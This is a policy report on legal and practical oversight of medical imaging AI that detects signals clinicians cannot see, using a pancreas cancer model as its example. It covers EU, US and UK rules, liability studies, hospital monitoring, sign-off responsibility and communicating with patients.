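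Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned during the Omnibus negotiations that AI devices in Section B would still be labelled high-risk but without meaningful high-risk duties. It argued that copying the Act's requirements into the device rules would not fix this. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* replies for the industry that a company selling AI for cancer pathology already has to prove clinical validity and monitor its product after sale, so a second procedure would add no useful safety check.

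That is a fair point about manufacturers but not about hospitals, because the device rules mostly cover the companies that make, import and sell devices. If Article 26 stopped applying, no other EU law would clearly require a hospital to give its overseers training and authority, or to suspend a tool that seemed dangerous. National laws might do so in some countries.

In December 2026, EU hospitals have few AI-specific duties when they use these tools. One is to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. The Omnibus softened this duty too, and the law now states explicitly that hospitals need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

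The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may matter more for now. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly, with exceptions that include explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score was itself such a decision when lenders relied heavily on it. If a hospital's clinicians routinely sign off a score they cannot assess, that score might also count as an automated decision, though the court has not applied this reasoning to a medical score.

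### Can a tool satisfy Article 14 if nobody can see its signal?

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Researchers disagree about how much "effectively" requires, and the disagreement matters most for tools of this kind.

A strict reading goes like this:

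1. Oversight is effective only if the overseer can prevent harm from wrong outputs.
2. To do that, the overseer has to recognise a wrong output when it appears.
3. Nobody can recognise a wrong output by looking if the signal is imperceptible.
4. So a tool that relies on such a signal fails Article 14, unless the overseer has some other way to recognise its errors.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues gave philosophical support for the second step in 2024, arguing that an effective overseer needs enough understanding of the situation as well as the power to change it. A radiologist who can cancel REDMOD's flags has that power but lacks the understanding.

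Ben Green, who works on information and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that people are often unable to do what oversight policies expect of them, and that such policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He was writing about governments, and proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Article 14 relies on oversight without evidence that it works. One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

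The more lenient reading is based on the qualifications in the text. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and manufacturers must give overseers the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not explicitly require one person to do all the overseeing, or to do it before each decision.

Gaube and colleagues describe an arrangement that would fit this reading. They separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results across many patients and has the tool retrained or the workflow changed. A third kind, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties. In their example of a tool that detects bleeding in the brain, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer checks for drift in the software's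 performance. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a hospital could in principle oversee REDMOD effectively without verifying any individual flag.

But they do not claim that this is always possible, and they list what should happen when effective oversight is "impossible or infeasible" among the open questions. Systemic oversight is also slow, so it may protect future patients from a fault but not the patient whose wrong output helped to reveal it.

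In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the Act requires manufacturers to enable awareness of automation bias, but does not regulate the bias itself. A manufacturer can put a warning in the manual, but it has little control over a hospital that gives each radiologist 150 scans a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities could easily enforce a duty about what people are aware of, and suggest that technical standards should draw on research into how people actually use AI. Awareness would be particularly unhelpful when the AI relies on a signal that radiologists cannot see. A radiologist who knows about automation bias may decide to be more sceptical, but cannot tell which flags are wrong.

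Whether a hospital's oversight counts as compliant could depend largely on how regulators test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but may pass oversight that doesn't work, with experiments on real overseers, which are expensive and depend on the setting. A hospital using REDMOD would do well on a checklist because it could name a qualified radiologist, document the training and show that the software can be turned off. If testers mixed known false alarms with correct flags and asked the radiologist to tell them apart by looking, the radiologist would probably perform close to chance, as UK arbitrators did when they reviewed flags on cancers that appeared later.

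On balance, the lenient reading fits the text better. The law's rule on face matching sets out a duty to verify, and the duties that cover medical devices are written differently. But the strict reading is right about one kind of product. If a manufacturer's only oversight measure is that a radiologist confirms each flag by eye, and radiologists cannot see what the tool detects, the measure cannot work and the tool should fail the oversight requirement. The manufacturer would have to offer a measure that could work, such as a confirmatory test after every flag together with monitoring of results. No court has ruled on any of this, and none is likely to before the article applies to devices.

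### The American line between devices and decision support

US federal law does contain a test that sounds like verification, but it decides which software the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out:

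1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic device.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a decision about an individual patient.

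The fourth criterion is close to Fok and Weld's idea that a useful explanation lets a person check the answer. But software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, and anything that analyses a scan fails the first. Imaging AI is therefore a device, however well a radiologist can check it. A calculator that estimates breast cancer risk from a woman's age and family history could meet the first criterion, but Allix5 fails it because it estimates a similar risk from her mammogram.

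The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), replaced it with another version on 29 January. National Law Review reports that the agency will consider how urgent a decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. That is sensible, because a doctor with two minutes to decide can't review much. Image analysis remains in the device category, since only Congress can change the first criterion.

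The FDA puts nearly all the duties for devices on the manufacturer, such as the testing, labelling and monitoring it required for Allix5. It does not generally tell doctors how to practise. A hospital's main duty under the device rules is to report harm. If a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If it may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer. This works poorly when AI misses a cancer, because staff can't report an error they don't know about.

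### What American hospitals must do

Breast imaging has stricter rules than the rest of radiology. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act, a qualified physician must interpret each mammogram, which seems to rule out Vara's autonomous mode in the United States. That duty covers the image but does not extend to checking an AI risk score produced from it. The Act also requires clinics to audit their results by following up positive mammograms and comparing them with biopsy results. Since the radiologist decides what counts as positive, the audit would not include an AI flag that the radiologist dismissed.

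A federal civil rights regulation that the US health department issued in 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids organisations that receive federal health funding, including nearly every hospital, from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule, but only as far as it extended sex discrimination to gender identity, so the duty on decision tools otherwise survived. The duty may not be permanent, because the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations each issued their own version of the wider rule.

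The wording fits older tools better than imaging AI. A kidney function formula that adds points for race plainly uses race as an input. A chest X-ray network takes in only pixels, yet Gichoya and colleagues found that such networks can recognise race almost perfectly. A hospital could argue that pixels do not "measure" race, so it has no duty to investigate the tool. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but without the duty to investigate, the hospital might never count the errors that would reveal a problem.

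Texas comes closest to requiring clinicians to check every output. A state law in force since September 2025 allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review all records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use it. A draft report is clearly such a record, and a score saved in the patient's file probably is too. But reviewing a record is easier than verifying it. A radiologist can read a pancreas flag, confirm that it belongs to the right patient and consider it alongside the symptoms without learning whether it is correct. A better-known California law, signed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, requires a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, so it does not affect how a hospital reads scans.

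The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. They ask hospitals to set up governance for AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, protect patient data, monitor the tools' performance, report safety problems confidentially, assess risks and bias, and train staff. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it. Its emphasis is much like that of Article 26, and it does not require a clinician to verify each output.

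### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where hospitals follow older and more general rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates manufacturers. Hospitals in the English health service must follow a safety standard called DCB0160, which requires them to have a clinical safety officer who is a qualified clinician. They must also record the hazards that a new digital system could create and how the hospital controls them. A signal that clinicians cannot perceive would be an obvious hazard to record.

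British regulations on medical radiation also require employers to make sure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each X-ray, mammogram or CT scan. As with the American mammography law, the duty is to evaluate the scan, so a radiologist who reports a normal pancreas has fulfilled it, whatever REDMOD's output was.

### Who answers for a wrong decision?

Complying with these rules does not settle who pays when a patient is harmed. In most countries, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, concludes that American doctors are safest from liability when they give standard care, even if the AI advised something else and turned out to be right.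 The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already intended to do.

This logic discourages doctors from acting on signals they cannot see. Standard care for a patient with a normal CT scan and no symptoms is to do nothing about the pancreas, so a doctor who ignores a REDMOD flag follows standard care. If a doctor orders an invasive test because of the flag alone and the test injures a healthy patient, the doctor will have to explain why the flag justified departing from standard care. This would change if professional guidelines began to recommend follow-up, as they now do for high AI risk scores in breast screening.

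Jurors may be more likely to side against a radiologist who misses an abnormality that the AI found. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the bleed case, 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. In the lung cancer case, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong weakened the effect, most clearly in the bleed case.

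In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults read a story about a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the AI advised an unusual dose, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose gained no similar benefit. Jurors therefore seem to give some weight to whether the doctor followed the AI, as well as to the standard of care that Price and colleagues describe.

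Both experiments used short written stories, and participants judged alone, without deliberating. More importantly, neither tested a finding that no radiologist could have seen. A defence lawyer would surely call experts to testify that the scan looked normal. Jurors might then decide that the radiologist did nothing wrong, or they might decide that the radiologist should have ordered another test because the scan could not settle the matter. A new version of Bernstein and colleagues' study could test this by telling half the participants that experts could not see the cancer. It would be easy to run and useful.

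Court cases offer little guidance. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched more than 800 US court decisions for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) and found 51 in which software had allegedly caused physical injury. Most involved ordinary software rather than AI. In one, *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after a hospital's ordering system failed to schedule the continuous oxygen monitoring the doctor meant to order. A federal appeals court let the claim against the software's maker go ahead. A fault in an image model's weights would be much harder to show a jury than the confusing menu at fault in that case.

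A patient who sues must also prove causation. Suppose an AI tool correctly flagged a patient's pancreas, the radiologist dismissed the flag, and the cancer appeared two years later. In many courts, the patient would have to show that acting on the flag would more likely than not have led to a better outcome. If the follow-up scan would have found only one in five such early cancers, the claim would probably fail, even if dismissing the flag was unreasonable. Some US states allow claims for a lost chance of recovery, and the patient might receive partial compensation there.

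A patient can also sue the manufacturer. In the United States, the route most imaging AI takes to market generally doesn't protect the company from such claims, but courts have sometimes hesitated to treat software as a product. Manufacturers can also argue that their duty was to warn the doctor, not the patient. The warning on Allix5's label could then help the company if a radiologist relied on the score when reading a mammogram.

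A new EU product liability directive, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026, strengthens patients' claims and explicitly covers software. A court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove. This could help people harmed by models that nobody can fully explain. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after that date, and it leaves the liability of doctors and hospitals to national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

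Hospitals can also be liable, for their employees' negligence and for their own decisions about equipment, staffing and policy. If a hospital leaves each radiologist to decide what to do about a flag on a normal-looking scan, every dismissed flag stays in the patient's record as possible evidence against that radiologist. If it sets a written rule, such as an MRI for every woman above a certain score, a radiologist who follows it has a much better defence. A court would then ask whether the hospital had good grounds for the rule.

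## Which oversight duties a hospital can carry out

To justify a rule about AI flags, a hospital needs to know how the tool performs on its own patients. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report some testing of this kind, but the usual methods work poorly when readers cannot see the signal.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimate from a 2025 American Hospital Association survey of 2,203 hospitals that 81% of US hospitals use some form of AI and 55% use it to help interpret images. Their paper covers adoption but not testing, so the newest national figures on testing come from the 2024 survey.

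In that round, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data. For bias the figure was 74%, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use. Fewer hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias). Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 44% of hospitals tested for bias in the 2023 round. That figure probably covers only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, since their share that year was also 44%. Another 29% had tested some or a few.

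The 2024 results also differ by type of hospital. These figures appear to count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| More than 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a group makes much more difference than size, presumably because a small hospital can borrow its group's data scientists.

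Hospitals reported these results themselves, and only about half of those invited replied. The questions covered all predictive AI that shows its results in the patient's electronic record, such as software that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals using AI for images got it only from sources other than their records company. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that it tests most of its models without ever having tested its lung nodule software.

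Closer studies of individual departments have found less testing. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* covered eight English radiotherapy departments, six of which used AI to outline organs. Only two reported auditing it, although staff can easily check an outline by eye. The 16 radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* most often described comparing AI results with radiology reports by hand, some time afterwards. They lacked time for this, and struggled to get colleagues to record AI errors consistently because doing so added to the colleagues' work.

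### What monitoring programmes catch

Mayo Clinic has one of the best-documented programmes. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how its staff monitor 17 imaging algorithms that the clinic built itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. IT staff receive automatic alerts about crashes each day. Every week, the team checks how often each algorithm ran and whether the scans have changed. Once a year, it reviews each algorithm in depth and asks users what they think of it.

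This monitoring has caught several faults. The weekly count for software that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero because someone had changed the label on a type of MRI scan, so those scans no longer reached the software. A prostate algorithm also stopped receiving scans, and the team retired it because a good alternative was already in use. Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing on images from new CT scanners. After each crash, a specialist had to draw the outline from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 minutes to 44. The annual review traced the problem to very large images and very thin slices.

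None of these discoveries required anyone to know whether an output was medically correct, so the same checks would work for a pancreas tool. For some algorithms, Mayo's staff find medical errors by studying how specialists correct the outlines by hand, but nobody could correct a flag on a normal-looking pancreas this way.

The American College of Radiology offers monitoring to hospitals that lack such a team. Its recognition programme, ARCH-AI, asks hospitals to attest that they have an AI committee, a list of their tools, local testing and continued monitoring. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) reports that most of the staff time this takes is spent when a tool goes live and when a scanner or the software changes.

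The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, does much of the measuring. It compares AI results with radiologists' reports, using a language model to identify whether, for example, a radiologist reported bleeding in the skull. Hospitals also send it patient demographics and details of each scan. *Assess-AI FAQs* lists fees from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 to register. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, though a hospital also needs staff to investigate disagreements between the AI and radiologists.

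The language models make mistakes too. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* used nine of them to read reports on 29,766 head CT scans to assess a commercial tool for detecting bleeds. The best reached an AUC of only 0.78.

The bigger problem for imperceptible signals is that such a registry treats the radiologist's report as the right answer. Suppose radiologists read 1,000 high-risk people's CT scans as normal, and a pancreas tool flags 138 of them, 22 correctly. The registry would count all 138 flags as disagreements and report 86% agreement. If a fault then stopped the tool from flagging anyone, agreement would rise to 100%, and the tool would appear to the hospital to have improved.

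Reviewing disagreements between the AI and the radiologist would not help much when the AI detects something clinicians cannot see. In Fornell's *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*, a manager at the large US radiology company says that human review helps to separate AI errors from reporting errors. Reviewers can do this for a missed bleed that is visible on the scan, but not for a correct flag on a pancreas that looks normal. A registry for tools that make such findings would have to collect patients' later diagnoses.

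### Following one tool through a hospital

REDMOD, the pancreas model, is still in trials, so this example uses an imaginary hospital. The hospital uses a similar tool only on CT scans of people already at high risk, for example because of new diabetes and weight loss, and expects the same 138 flags per 1,000 people.

| Step | What a person can judge | What a person cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Whether the evidence comes from similar patients, and whether the hospital can follow up the flags | Whether the tool will be as accurate here |
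| Silent trial | How many people it flags, and whether it outlines the pancreas properly | Whether new flags are correct, until outcomes arrive |
| Threshold | How many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis | The exact trade-off, without local outcomes |
| Radiologist's report | Whether the scan shows a mass, a widened duct or a flaw in the image | Whether a flag on a normal-looking pancreas is correct |
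| Follow-up | The patient's other risks, fitness for surgery and wishes | Whether a clear follow-up scan means there is no early cancer |
| Telling the patient | Whether the patient understands the odds | Whether this patient's flag is one of the correct ones |
| Recording disagreement | Why a clinician departed from the hospital's rule | Who was right, until outcomes arrive |
| Switching off | Whether the number of flags has changed suddenly | Whether the tool has started to miss slightly more cancers |

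A committee should decide whether to adopt the tool, and it should include a pancreas specialist as well as radiologists and IT staff, because most of the work comes after the tool flags a scan. On present evidence, the committee should refuse to use such a tool outside a trial, because nobody has shown that acting on the flags helps patients, and doctors have no follow-up test that reliably finds such early cancers. The remaining steps assume that later trials turn out well.

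The hospital first runs the tool in a silent trial, with its flags hidden. International Business Times' *AI Spots Hidden Signs of Pancreatic Cancer Years Before Diagnosis* (2026) reported that REDMOD found signs 475 days before diagnosis on average, so the hospital would typically wait more than a year to learn that a flag was correct. It can get rougher results sooner by running the tool on scans from three or more years ago. It must also decide before the trial whether anyone may look at the hidden flags, since some of the flagged patients will have cancer. Keeping the flags hidden is defensible while nobody knows whether they are reliable at this hospital, but an ethics committee should agree to it first.

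Suppose raising the threshold for flagging a patient would reduce the flags from 138 to 70 and the correct ones from 22 to 15. The hospital would miss seven more cancers and spare 61 people a false alarm, or about nine people for each additional missed cancer. Doctors and patients can reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile. The same choice arises with a model that estimates cancer risk in people with pancreatic cysts. Its developers write that hospitals would have to "balance earlier cancer detection against downstream testing" (In Touch with Science, *AI could help gauge cancer risk*, 2026). But that model uses written scan reports and medical records, including the size of the cyst and the width of the duct, so a doctor can check its inputs.

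The hospital may also have limited freedom to adjust the tool. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends changing thresholds where necessary, but recalibrating a model locally only if the product supports it and the law permits.

The radiologist should read the scan and record the findings before seeing the tool's flag, so that the findings and the flag remain separate evidence. After opening the flag, the radiologist checks the tool's outline of the pancreas and looks again for visible signs. If there are none, the report should state that the pancreas looks normal, that the tool flagged it, and that looking at the scan cannot settle whether the flag is correct. The report should not call the flag a false positive, because nobody knows that yet.

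The doctor who ordered the scan may be a urologist looking for kidney stones, with no experience of pancreatic cancer and no plan for following up an unexpected flag. Such flags are likely to become more common. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) describes a model called Percival that can run in the background and screen for diseases unrelated to the reason for the scan.

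The hospital should therefore send every flag to one pancreas clinic, which books the follow-up scan under a standing rule. A doctor there can cancel the scan for a stated reason, for example if the patient is dying of another illness. A normal-looking CT scan should not count, because every patient in this group has one.

**Recording disagreement.** The hospital should record the radiologist's reading before and after seeing the AI's flag, the software version, any departure from the rule and the reason for it, and the follow-up result. Staff should mark the flag as unresolved until the patient is diagnosed with cancer or three years have passed. If they marked it as an error after the first clear follow-up scan, the hospital would underestimate the tool's accuracy and might switch off one that works.

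**Switching off.** In its new guidance on imaging AI, the American College of Radiology asks practices to define stop rules. One rule could be based on the number of flags. If the hospital runs the tool on 100 people a month, it should expect about 14 flags, and could investigate any month with three or fewer or with 25 or more. Another rule could be to pause the tool after a software update or a change of scanner until staff have retested it.

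The hospital can base a third rule on the clinic's findings, which arrive much sooner than three-year outcomes. If the follow-up scan detects 60% of cancers, the clinic should find about 13 among 138 flagged people if the tool works, but only two or three if it is useless. If the scan detects only 20%, the clinic would find about four with a working tool and one with a useless tool, and that difference is too small to rely on. A better follow-up test would therefore help the hospital monitor the tool as well as treat patients.

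A hospital that switches the tool off still has a duty to the people the tool has already flagged. It should tell them what has happened and offer to complete their follow-up.

### Should a clinician sign for a signal nobody can see?

In many hospitals, a radiologist's signature is the final step before anyone acts on an AI output. Critics argue that this is unfair when the radiologist cannot judge the output. Their name for the problem, the "moral crumple zone", comes from a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

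One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on them, although years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Applied to a pancreas flag, the critics' argument is as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people only for errors they had a real chance to prevent.
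2. A radiologist who looks at a normal pancreas cannot tell whether the flag is correct.
3. A signature nevertheless makes the radiologist appear to have checked it.
4. So the radiologist takes the blame for an error that the manufacturer or the hospital was better placed to prevent, and they have less reason to fix its cause.

The signature may also mislead the patient, who could reasonably think that a doctor has confirmed the result.

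Defenders of sign-off reuse two of the arguments for checking every output: somebody has to answer for the decision, and a clinician knows the patient's context. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls final supervision by a radiologist indispensable for safety and for managing legal liability. A patient can ask a named doctor to explain a decision and reconsider it. Some radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* felt that the duty of care was ultimately theirs, while others thought they shared responsibility with the manufacturer.

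The defenders are right that context matters, as with the dying patient whose follow-up scan the clinic cancels. But this is a reason to have a doctor sign the decision about follow-up, not to have a radiologist sign that the flag is correct. In an earlier draft of its guidance, the American College of Radiology blurred these two duties. It held both practices and physicians responsible for the care they give, but also wanted every user to be able to judge whether the output was correct.

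A hospital may do better to divide responsibility for a pancreas tool as it does for blood tests. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a potassium result has not repeated the measurement, and nobody expects the doctor to guarantee it. The laboratory's director answers for the analyser. For the pancreas tool, the radiologist would sign for the reading of the scan and the quality of the image, and the clinic doctor for the decision about follow-up. A named director would answer for the tool's record, its threshold and the decision to keep using it, and the manufacturer would still answer for defects in the software.

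The main risk of dividing responsibility is that everyone blames someone else. In the 2024 hospital survey, 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. A committee can advise, but one person needs the authority to stop the tool and the duty to explain why it is still running. With that person in place, dividing the signatures is fairer than asking a radiologist to sign for everything. Patients lose nothing, because the radiologist's signature never showed that the flag was correct.

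### What to tell patients

Hospitals have to decide whether to tell patients that AI will examine their scans, and what to tell patients whose scans it flags. In the earlier draft, the American College of Radiology encouraged openness with patients even where the law does not require it. For a tool that marks broken wrists, a general notice is probably enough, because a radiologist checks the mark and the patient receives an ordinary diagnosis.

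A pancreas tool needs more than that, because a flag may lead to years of scans and worry that the patient never asked for. Doctors who order broad genetic tests face a similar problem and often ask patients beforehand whether they want to hear about findings unrelated to the reason for the test. A hospital could ask patients a similar question before it runs the tool. Some people would rather not know about a risk that doctors may be unable to confirm or treat, and a flag in the medical record could also affect an application for life insurance.

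Patients can't properly consent to a follow-up scan without knowing the reason for it, so the hospital should tell them about the flag before the scan, even though most flags are false. Many patients also read their radiology reports online, sometimes before a doctor has called them. Where the law allows the hospital to hold the result back, it should arrange for the clinic to speak to the patient before the flag appears in the online record.

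In that conversation, the doctor should explain that the scan looked normal to the radiologist and that nobody can confirm the flag by looking. The odds are easier to grasp as numbers of people. Of 100 people with this result, about 16 will be diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within three years and about 84 will not. Before agreeing to the follow-up scan, the patient also needs to know that a clear result would lower the risk but not remove it.

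Hospitals also need to word results carefully for people the tool does not flag. In this example the tool misses eight of the 30 cancers, so about one in 100 of these people will still be diagnosed within three years, down from an initial risk of three in 100. If the hospital tells them that AI has "cleared" their pancreas, some may wait too long before seeing a doctor about new symptoms.
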